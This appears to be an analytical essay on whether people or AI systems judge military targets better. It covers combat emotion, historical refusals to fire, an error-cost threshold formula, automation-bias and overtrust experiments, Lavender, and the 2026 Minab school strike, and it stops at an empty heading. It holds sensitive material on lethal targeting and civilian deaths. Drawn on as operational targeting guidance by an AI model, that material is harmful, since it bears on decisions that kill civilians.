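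The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that more than a third of the troops thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders. She overstated this, since one in ten troops admitted mistreating someone. But far more approved of torture than admitted any mistreatment, so most of those who approved did hold back. If Pollock is right about the reason, good leaders protected civilians from soldiers who cared little about them.

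The survey cannot show that anger caused the mistreatment, because the angriest soldiers may also have had the most contact with hostile crowds. Soldiers may also under-report their own misconduct. And the survey counted kicks and broken property, so it does not measure how often anger leads to a wrongful killing.

Experiments on fear provide better evidence about cause. Heller cites a study by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues in which police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Making the officers anxious almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20 per cent. Katherine Gamble and colleagues found that infantry soldiers under high stress shot at more targets, both friends and enemies. Anger also seems to harm judgement, by making people less willing to take in new information.

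From this evidence, Heller concludes that the harm done by stress and anger far outweighs any good that compassion does in combat. He may be right about infantry, but none of these studies measured how many people compassion saved.

### Petrov, Thompson and the soldiers at Anzio

Three famous cases seem to show moral investment saving lives, although the people involved held back for quite different reasons.

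On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

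Petrov mainly reasoned better than the computer, using knowledge its designers had not given it. He surely cared about the result, but that did not determine what he should report. If the missiles had been real, his report could have deprived his country of its few minutes of warning. An equally conscientious officer who trusted the satellites more might have reported an attack to protect the same people.

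On 16 March 1968, Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson flew a scout helicopter over the Vietnamese village of My Lai while American infantry murdered several hundred civilians there. He saw bodies in a ditch and no sign of enemy fire. When soldiers advanced on villagers hiding in a bunker, he landed between the two groups and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out, and his reports helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

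Thompson could see more of the village from the air than any one soldier could, but the men on the ground were close enough to see that they were shooting infants. He differed from them mostly in his values, or in still acting on values they were supposed to share. His distance from the infantry company may have helped him. The company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, while Thompson belonged to another unit and had taken no part in the killing, so he had no need to justify it.

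Thompson's is the strongest of the three cases for keeping people involved, because he resisted a crime that others were committing under orders. Heller replies that engineers could build weapons that will not attack anyone they identify as a civilian, whatever their commander orders. Arkin proposed that changing such a rule should require permission from two people, but this won't prevent a massacre if both of them want it. A government that plans to kill civilians could also buy weapons without the rule, whereas it can never be sure that none of its pilots will resist as Thompson did.

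At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away. They knew he was an enemy soldier and that they could lawfully kill him, but they thought he should live, so better information would not have changed their decision. Walzer admires their decision, but their sergeant was angry because the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

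Heller agrees with the sergeant that mercy can lead to deaths later. The German might have gone on to kill British soldiers, or to murder prisoners or Jews. If enough soldiers on one side refused to fire, that side would lose, which would be terrible if it was resisting an aggressor. But nobody knows what the German did next, and he might equally have surrendered a week later. Heller's point shows that sparing an enemy doesn't always save the most lives, but it doesn't show that such mercy usually causes more deaths than it prevents.

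In another of Walzer's examples, a soldier's genuine reluctance to kill did not save the target. The poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, was looking through a telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

### The refusals that nobody recorded

People remember stories like Petrov's because they are extraordinary and turned out well. To know whether a habit of holding back saves lives, someone would also have to count the times it went wrong. When soldiers hold fire on a driver at a checkpoint, he drives on and nobody opens an inquiry. If he was carrying a bomb that explodes in a market the next day, investigators may never connect it with the soldiers who let him through.

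Failed attempts to be careful mostly come to light after disasters. The gunship crew at Kunduz doubted their target and asked sensible questions, and we know this only because they then destroyed a hospital. Crews who asked the same questions and avoided a mistake left no comparable report. We therefore cannot use the published cases to estimate how often concern leads people to the truth or how often it only delays the wrong decision.

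Missing records also weaken Heller's case. He cites the Early Warning Project's list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. But a list of massacres leaves out the orders that soldiers quietly ignored. It also includes places where the killers' leaders wanted civilians dead, and those leaders would have been very unlikely to choose machines that would not carry out such orders.

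Heller adds that about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat. Even if this is accurate, the figure does not measure how often people show mercy, because a soldier who fires in one battle may spare someone in another.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the bolder claim that people with good training and character can be stopped by something that matters even when they are not looking for it. The soldiers at Anzio fit this description, but the drone operators in Kabul, who missed the child in their video, do not. Wood and Rebera offer arguments and examples but no test, so it is unclear which case is more typical.

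They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out, and write that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". They advise a commander to use automation when she expects to run short of judgement. This is sensible, but it requires her to recognise her own decline, which is hard for tired or overconfident people.

### Commanders who never see the target

Except for Petrov, the people in these stories were looking at the person they might kill, while an authorising commander usually looks at a file. Heller argues that compassion has little relevance to a bomber crew at 25,000 feet or to a drone operator whose targets are smudges on a screen. That seems too strong for drone operators, who may watch the same family for days, but it is a fair concern about a general who spends a few minutes on each strike.

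Distance reduces harmful emotions too, which is part of Heller's case for certifying weapons before a battle. A commander approving the warehouse strike benefits from distance in much the same way, so Heller cannot fairly dismiss the commander's compassion because of distance while assuming that the commander feels an infantryman's rage.

Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks people may stay morally involved even when a machine does the killing. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), he compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to a company commander, who cannot control every Marine but still feels responsible if one of them commits a crime. Operators might therefore suffer moral injury, lasting distress at having done or allowed something they believe to be wrong. Others, including the analyst Paul Scharre, have suggested that such weapons would presumably spare soldiers some of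 that suffering.

Alexander's argument is theoretical, and even if he is right, an officer who feels remorse after a strike may not have been careful before it. He could feel terrible about the families in the warehouse because he had approved the file without reading it properly. Remorse can lead him to protect the next family only if he learns what went wrong and is still in a position to approve strikes.

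Staff work makes this harder, because the analyst and the commander can each leave the moral question to the other. Each also has a reason to conform, because they answer to someone whose views they probably know. A force could counter this without needing anyone to feel more compassion, by asking one officer to argue against each target before the commander gives an opinion, and by telling everyone afterwards who was in the building.

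### How to measure the effect

A good experiment would give experienced targeting officers realistic files on buildings whose true use the researchers already know. It would randomly assign the officers to at least three groups. One group would work as usual. A second would be scored on accuracy and would expect to explain each decision to a respected reviewer whose views they didn't know. A third would have the same scoring and reviewer, but its files would also include the names, photographs and daily routines of people living nearby, to make vivid whom a strike might harm.

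Comparing the scored groups would separate the effect of moral concern from that of simply wanting to be right. Researchers would have to count wrongly approved civilian buildings separately from wrongly spared military ones, or they could mistake caution for better judgement. They should also record whether officers looked for evidence that a building was not a military target, and run a program on the same files.

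The experiment would need many decisions unless the effect was large. If concern for the neighbours cut wrongful approvals from 16 to 7 per cent, researchers would need about 190 decisions on civilian buildings in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect a fall from 10 to 8 per cent, they would need about 3,200 per group. Both figures assume independent decisions, so researchers would need more if each officer judged many files.

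Officers would still know that nobody could die in the simulation, which might weaken the concern being studied. An armed force could partly make up for this by auditing a random sample of its real decisions, including decisions not to strike, and sending investigators to find out what each building had been used for. The audit could show whether the officers who checked most carefully were right more often, though investigators could not always reach the buildings or trust what they were told there.

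## Whether people and machines decide better together

An army doesn't have to choose between officers and a program, though an experiment that gave both the same files could show which was right more often. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay set out a third position, that machines should predict and people should judge. They define prediction as filling in missing information, such as whether a warehouse holds rockets, and judgement as deciding what matters and how much. They argue that AI makes human judgement more valuable by making prediction easier, because somebody has to decide what to do with all the predictions.

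The legal scholar Peter Margulies starts from human error instead. He wants armed forces to use AI to warn people before they make mistakes like the one at Kunduz.

### The error-cost threshold

In its simplest form, the division is a short calculation. A commander has to decide whether to attack a truck that may be a rocket launcher. Let *p* be the probability that it is one, *B* the benefit of destroying a real launcher and *C* the cost of destroying an innocent truck, and count doing nothing as zero. The expected value of attacking is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is above zero only if

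*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the commander thinks a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, *C* is 9*B* and the threshold is 90 per cent. If a mistake is only as bad as a correct strike is good, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The machine estimates *p*, and people set *C* and *B*. Only the ratio of *C* to *B* affects the threshold, so people don't have to assign an absolute value to a life.

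The rule can also cover people next door whom the bomb will harm whether or not the truck is a launcher. If *D* is the cost of that harm, the threshold rises to (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*). If *C* is still nine times *B* and *D* is half of *B*, the commander needs to be 95 per cent sure. If *D* is as large as *B*, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and no degree of certainty justifies the attack. This is a crude version of proportionality and has the same difficulty, because officers disagree about how large *D* is compared with *B*.

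The calculation also depends on *p* being the actual probability that an alarm is correct. In the village where 20 of 1,000 vehicles were military, only 28 per cent of the alarms from a 95 per cent accurate system were correct. A commander who mistook the accuracy figure for *p* would think that every alarm cleared the 90 per cent threshold, but each attack would have an expected value of 0.28*B* − 0.72 × 9*B*, a loss about six times as large as the gain from destroying a launcher.

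### Limits set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks people can do their share of the work entirely beforehand. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) discusses weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, and compares them to an office thermostat. Someone who sets it to 72°F controls the temperature, even though the thermostat turns the heating on and off automatically.

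In a harder version, a smart thermostat tracks how warm its owner feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says the thermostat was still under its owner's control, but the owner failed in his duty because he forgot about his colleague.

An officer could similarly confine a drone to one valley, allow it to attack only launchers it identifies with more than 90 per cent confidence, and have it return after an hour. Wood calls a system used this way "will-extending", since it carries out what its user has decided, and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems. Setting these limits resembles certification before use, except that the officer sets them for one mission. Wood also points out that a person at the controls doesn't guarantee control, because an operator can press the button without understanding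 the machine or the situation. If he is right, an officer who approves every name on a ranked list may have less control than one who launches an autonomous drone under tight limits.

The thermostat example is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. It is less reassuring about the mistakes themselves, since the colleague falls ill either way. An officer who fixes the threshold in advance has to use one value of *C* for every truck in the valley, including one full of children that the software mistakes for a launcher.

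### Why prediction and judgement don't stay apart

In practice, the software that estimates *p* also influences how people set *C* and *B*, and how long they have to think about them.

A program that ranks forty buildings determines which one the commander examines first. If its summary of the warehouse file mentions the night-time trucks but leaves out the aid schedule, he may carefully weigh the neighbours' lives against rockets that don't exist. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Branka Marijan of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares makes the broader point that AI affects which information gets priority, which options look credible and how much time people have for independent thought.

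Whoever sets the software's alarm threshold also makes a judgment about how serious mistakes are. A commander who sees only buildings that score above 60 per cent never learns which of them a stricter setting would have removed. According to Military Times, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that when commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that people defined. This is true, but those people may not be the ones approving the strike.

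The target file omits much of what belongs in *B* and *C*. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that a lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a local community. A program that scores only military value will make such a strike look better than it is. But when the program produces a list that a commander can reject, Summers's claim that AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it, is too strong.

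Speed matters because checking a target is often worth more than attacking at once. Suppose a commander is 92 per cent sure that a truck is a launcher, just above the threshold. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.92*B* − 0.08 × 9*B*, or 0.2*B*. If he could wait for an observer to identify the truck, he would attack only if it was a launcher. Even if half of the launchers escaped or fired in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.46*B*, more than twice as much. He should attack at once only if the chance of losing the target is above 78 per cent. A staff that fires on every alarm over the threshold loses the benefit of checking.

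People also make predictions that machines might miss. The September hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison may have been merciful too, but his better estimate of *p* saved them. Under a strict division of labour, a machine would have made that estimate and would have had to weigh a frightened face against a machine gun. People can misread faces too, so this case doesn't show that soldiers should usually overrule the machine.

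### Following wrong advice

To judge a machine's predictions, people have to notice when one is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving people advice from a supposed AI and seeing whether they change their minds.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

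People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short training course could make operators' decisions worse.

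But the curve shows how often advice changed people's answers, and sometimes changing an answer was the right choice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of 5 practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check each aircraft against a guide to wing and tail shapes. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. The rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences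 such as age and practice scores.

This is encouraging, and so is the finding that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The young members of the public hardly responded to that difference. Military training may be the reason, but the study cannot establish this because fewer than half of the cadets invited took part and chatbots became popular in the three years between the two surveys. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a target or a civilian when the software raises no alarm.

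Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. This may overstate distrust of AI, because the figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The study counted 516, nearly all of them, and in many the advice must have matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

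Ignoring a machine when it is correct can be disastrous, as it was on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct identification of the plane as a civilian airliner, but according to Fogarty they instead disregarded the plane's altitude.

### Decisions to kill on random advice

People did much worse when they could not check the machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that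 mistakes could kill children.

The robot warned participants that it could be wrong. In fact, it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot disagreed only half the time, so its advice lowered overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. A talking humanoid had slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box, but people still deferred to the text-box machine in 65 per cent of disagreements.

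The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Most were unsure of their memory, nobody told them how often the robot was right, and the online group rated it as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to defer to a better judge, but people who get no feedback may defer in the same way to a bad one, and commanders often get no feedback.

Moral reluctance offered some protection against the robot's influence. In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, but the robot still often persuaded them to kill people they had identified as civilians.

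The participants were civilians doing a memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. Still, a commander reading the warehouse file is in one respect more like these participants than like the cadets with their aircraft guide, because he can't look inside the building.

People seem to resist a machine more when it gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military dilemmas, found that participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None spoke of following the robot blindly, although people can be wrong about what influenced them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's division requires trusting machines about facts and people about values, which gives little protection if the machines' facts are wrong.

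### When a team is worse than one analyst

Whether a team does better than its members depends largely on what happens when they disagree. In the Pentagon data from 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven 60 per cent. If each has to label an object as military or civilian, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 43 per cent of cases, and the analyst will be right in more than three-quarters of those.

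| What the analyst does after a disagreement | Correct labels overall |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 84% |
| Follows the software two times in three | 68% |
| Always follows the software | 60% |
| Looks again, and gets nine in ten of these cases right | 89% |

An analyst who behaved like Holbrook's participants would make worse decisions with the software than without it. The software would help if a disagreement between the two only triggered a second look, which is close to what Margulies wants. The gain would be smaller if people and software tended to make the same mistakes.

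Second looks would also take 72 hours of work a day for 1,000 daily targets, assuming ten minutes for each disagreement. Nine analysts on eight-hour shifts could do that.

### The Air Force's planning tests

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments to test how well AI planning tools could produce possible plans, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. The experiments were called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

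The second, in August, succeeded mostly on speed. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that a headquarters produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But not all of the machine's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A tired officer is more likely to miss an error like that than an obvious one.

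The third experiment, in September, produced the most impressive result for machines. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to devise plans, and assessors judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team had seen no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes generate.

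Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, including protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand. They forgot some of this material, while the software retained it. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations.

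The comparison resembles Heller's between a machine and an exhausted recruit. It is fair if war puts inexperienced staff in front of unfamiliar problems, as it well might, but it is weak evidence about experienced planners doing their usual work. It also compares people against machines, and the Air Force's account gives no score for plans that people made with the tools' help, although one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

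Even with the best tool, people would still have plenty to check. If each plan has a 3 per cent chance of being unsound, and the flaws are independent, about a quarter of ten-plan batches will contain at least one unsound plan. The assessors also judged only whether a plan would work against the given targets, so a plan they rated tactically valid could still send aircraft to bomb the wrong building.

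### How long people take to approve a target

Published figures on Maven usually cover the whole targeting process and rarely the moment of approval. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, which reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven made targeting 100 times faster. The older cell had about 100 times as many staff, so that figure may describe the labour saved rather than speed.

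In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Neither these times nor Kurilla's figure of a thousand targets a day shows how long an officer looked at a target before approving it. The Pentagon also didn't mention time when it gave its assurance about a human in the loop.

The best-known claim about approval time comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in April 2024 on Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* quotes the central passage, in which one source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers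 to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

The Israeli military denied this. In a statement the Guardian published the same month, it said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, write that the claim about seconds was probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

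Abraham relied on unnamed insiders, and the military had an obvious interest in denying what they said. Records showing when staff opened and approved each file could settle the matter, but neither side has published any. It is well established that Israel used such software to help generate targets on a large scale, but not how long a typical approval took.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem remains but moves to an earlier decision. Commanders who accepted a system that was right nine times in ten would in effect be judging that killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as killing the right one is good, and they would have to leave everyone else in the house out of that judgment. Even with an hour to review each name, a careful officer at the screen could do little about such a policy.

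### Moral deskilling

Some critics fear that officers who work with these systems will gradually lose the ability to judge. The sociologist Harry Braverman used the word "deskilling" in 1974 to describe how machines made factory workers' crafts lose their value. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to morality in war. She follows Aristotle in holding that people become brave or just by repeatedly doing brave or just things. An officer who has argued over a hundred doubtful targets has practised noticing what matters. If software settles most of those cases, new officers will get much less of that practice.

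This would undermine the division of labour, since the people who are supposed to set *C* and *B* would slowly get worse at it. A force might not notice for years, because its older officers would still know how to do it.

Güneysu finds the argument convincing, mainly because researchers have seen deskilling in civilian work. One study described how technology fragmented nurses' work. But the ethicist Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to be "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott, in a paper on Vallor's theory, call her claim about the military speculative. Nurses who stop doing a task by hand may get worse at it, but that doesn't mean they care less about patients.

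Güneysu thinks early signs of this dehumanisation are visible in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers have ridiculed dead and grieving civilians. He accepts that further research must establish how much of it comes from AI. AI may contribute very little. In 2006, long before Lavender or the Maven Smart System existed, fewer than half of the American soldiers surveyed in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

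The argument also assumes that officers used to learn something from approving strikes. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that practice without feedback mostly builds confidence rather than skill. If a commander never learned who was in the buildings he bombed, he had little skill to lose to software, although it would remove his chance to acquire any. A force could test for deskilling by having officers judge files without software before they start using it and again a year later, then comparing the change in their performance with that of colleagues who worked without it all year.

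### Remedies and the evidence for them

Most of the remedies that experts proposed in 2026 try to make human approval mean more than pressing a button. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the September hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wants tests that put operators under realistic time pressure and check whether they can interrupt the system. Marijan calls for officers with the training, time and authority to challenge a recommendation, and for records that an outside reviewer could trace. Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgements people should keep. These proposals are sensible, but they come without evidence that any of them reduces wrongful strikes.

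Training has slightly more support, because the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. At the hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces, with special courses for people who work on targeting. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that courses that are too short could lead people to rely on AI too much.

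Another idea, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, is to make people deliberate before they hear the machine's advice, or to show the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own results give reason for doubt, because participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke and most still deferred to it. Requiring people to explain their first answer might work better, but nobody seems to have tried this on decisions to kill.

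Explanations of a machine's output can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, according to a review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. So a better program could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. A headquarters could counter this by adding files on buildings it knows to be civilian to the queue and telling officers afterwards which ones they had approved. That would give officers practice and feedback, and measure how closely they were reading.

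Feldstein wants the Pentagon to review real strikes to find out whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets correctly. He said a bigger question is to what extent the Pentagon is collecting data. In May its inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding the platform that managed their data, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to mistaken attacks on civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon identify cases involving AI in its annual report on civilian casualties, which the law does not require.

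## The Minab school strike of February 2026

The mistaken attack that has most sharply raised the question of AI's role took place on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building was full because the Iranian school week starts on Saturday. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

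The Minab strike resembles the invented warehouse case more closely than the Vincennes, Kunduz or Kabul cases do. The target was a fixed building, planners had years to study it, and their file on it was out of date.

### Counting the dead

Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. An Associated Press passage quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* breaks the deaths down into 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has published no count.

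The Airwars figure has the best support, because its researchers identified the victims by name and traced many of their family ties. It is a minimum, so some of the 25 additional people in the state media total may be victims nobody has identified. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said that only sources close to the Iranian regime had confirmed any number. That caution was fair then, but much of it no longer applies now that the victims' names have been published.

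### What is official

Almost everything known about the cause of the strike comes from anonymous officials. On the record, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside US Central Command, which ran the campaign, would lead an investigation. As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

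Unnamed officials have said much more. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two early stages of damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility within a week. The investigating general's findings reached Central Command in April. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, sources told Bloomberg in October that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, still listed the causes as undisclosed.

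Cohen's sources also say nobody had ordered the usual third stage of assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They suspect leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing finding from the agency. A US official said the independent investigation replaced that stage. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from it.

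In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission publicly concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding, which is not binding, covers both Minab and a strike on Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. The mission said that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence", a much harsher judgement than the Pentagon's sources have offered.

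### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the Revolutionary Guard's base were still part of the same compound. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cites an analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separated them by 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and rows marked on the ground for assembly. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* repeats the Associated Press's finding that the school had a website and that online maps labelled it as a school.

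Some of the school's pupils may have been the children of naval officers, and the school may still have had links to the Guard. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active missile base. None of this makes the school a lawful target, because officers' children are civilians and a building near military facilities becomes a military objective only through its own use.

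The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the American database of potential targets. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For Minab, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to one of the Post's sources. The entry still described a military site, but the Post's sources disagree about what kind. One said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another spoke of an arms depot in the same area.

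An American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, nearly seven years before the strike, but in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. Commanders faced an epistemic limit that their own organisation had created, as it had at Kunduz.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared. The people who checked the target may have had an image of a school and an entry that listed it as a naval building. In that case, a reasoning limit also contributed, because they interpreted the image to fit the entry.

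### The warnings

CNN reported on 7 July that commanders had reason to doubt the entry even without knowing about the analyst's note. The Pentagon's targeting software carried warnings that some of the Iranian records were out of date and needed another review. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that, according to three sources, senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that approving the strikes despite the warnings contributed directly to the attack on the school.

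The staff had tried to update the list. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that analysts started with mobile and more threatening targets and had not reached many of the fixed sites when the war began. This order was sensible if the main concern was missing a launcher that had moved, but it was bad for civilians because the occupants of a fixed site can also change.

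If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew the old entries might no longer be accurate and accepted the risk when they bypassed the warnings. That was a judgement about values rather than an epistemic limit or a simple failure of reasoning, because they were deciding how much danger to whoever might now be in those buildings was worth a faster start to the war.

### What Maven and Claude did

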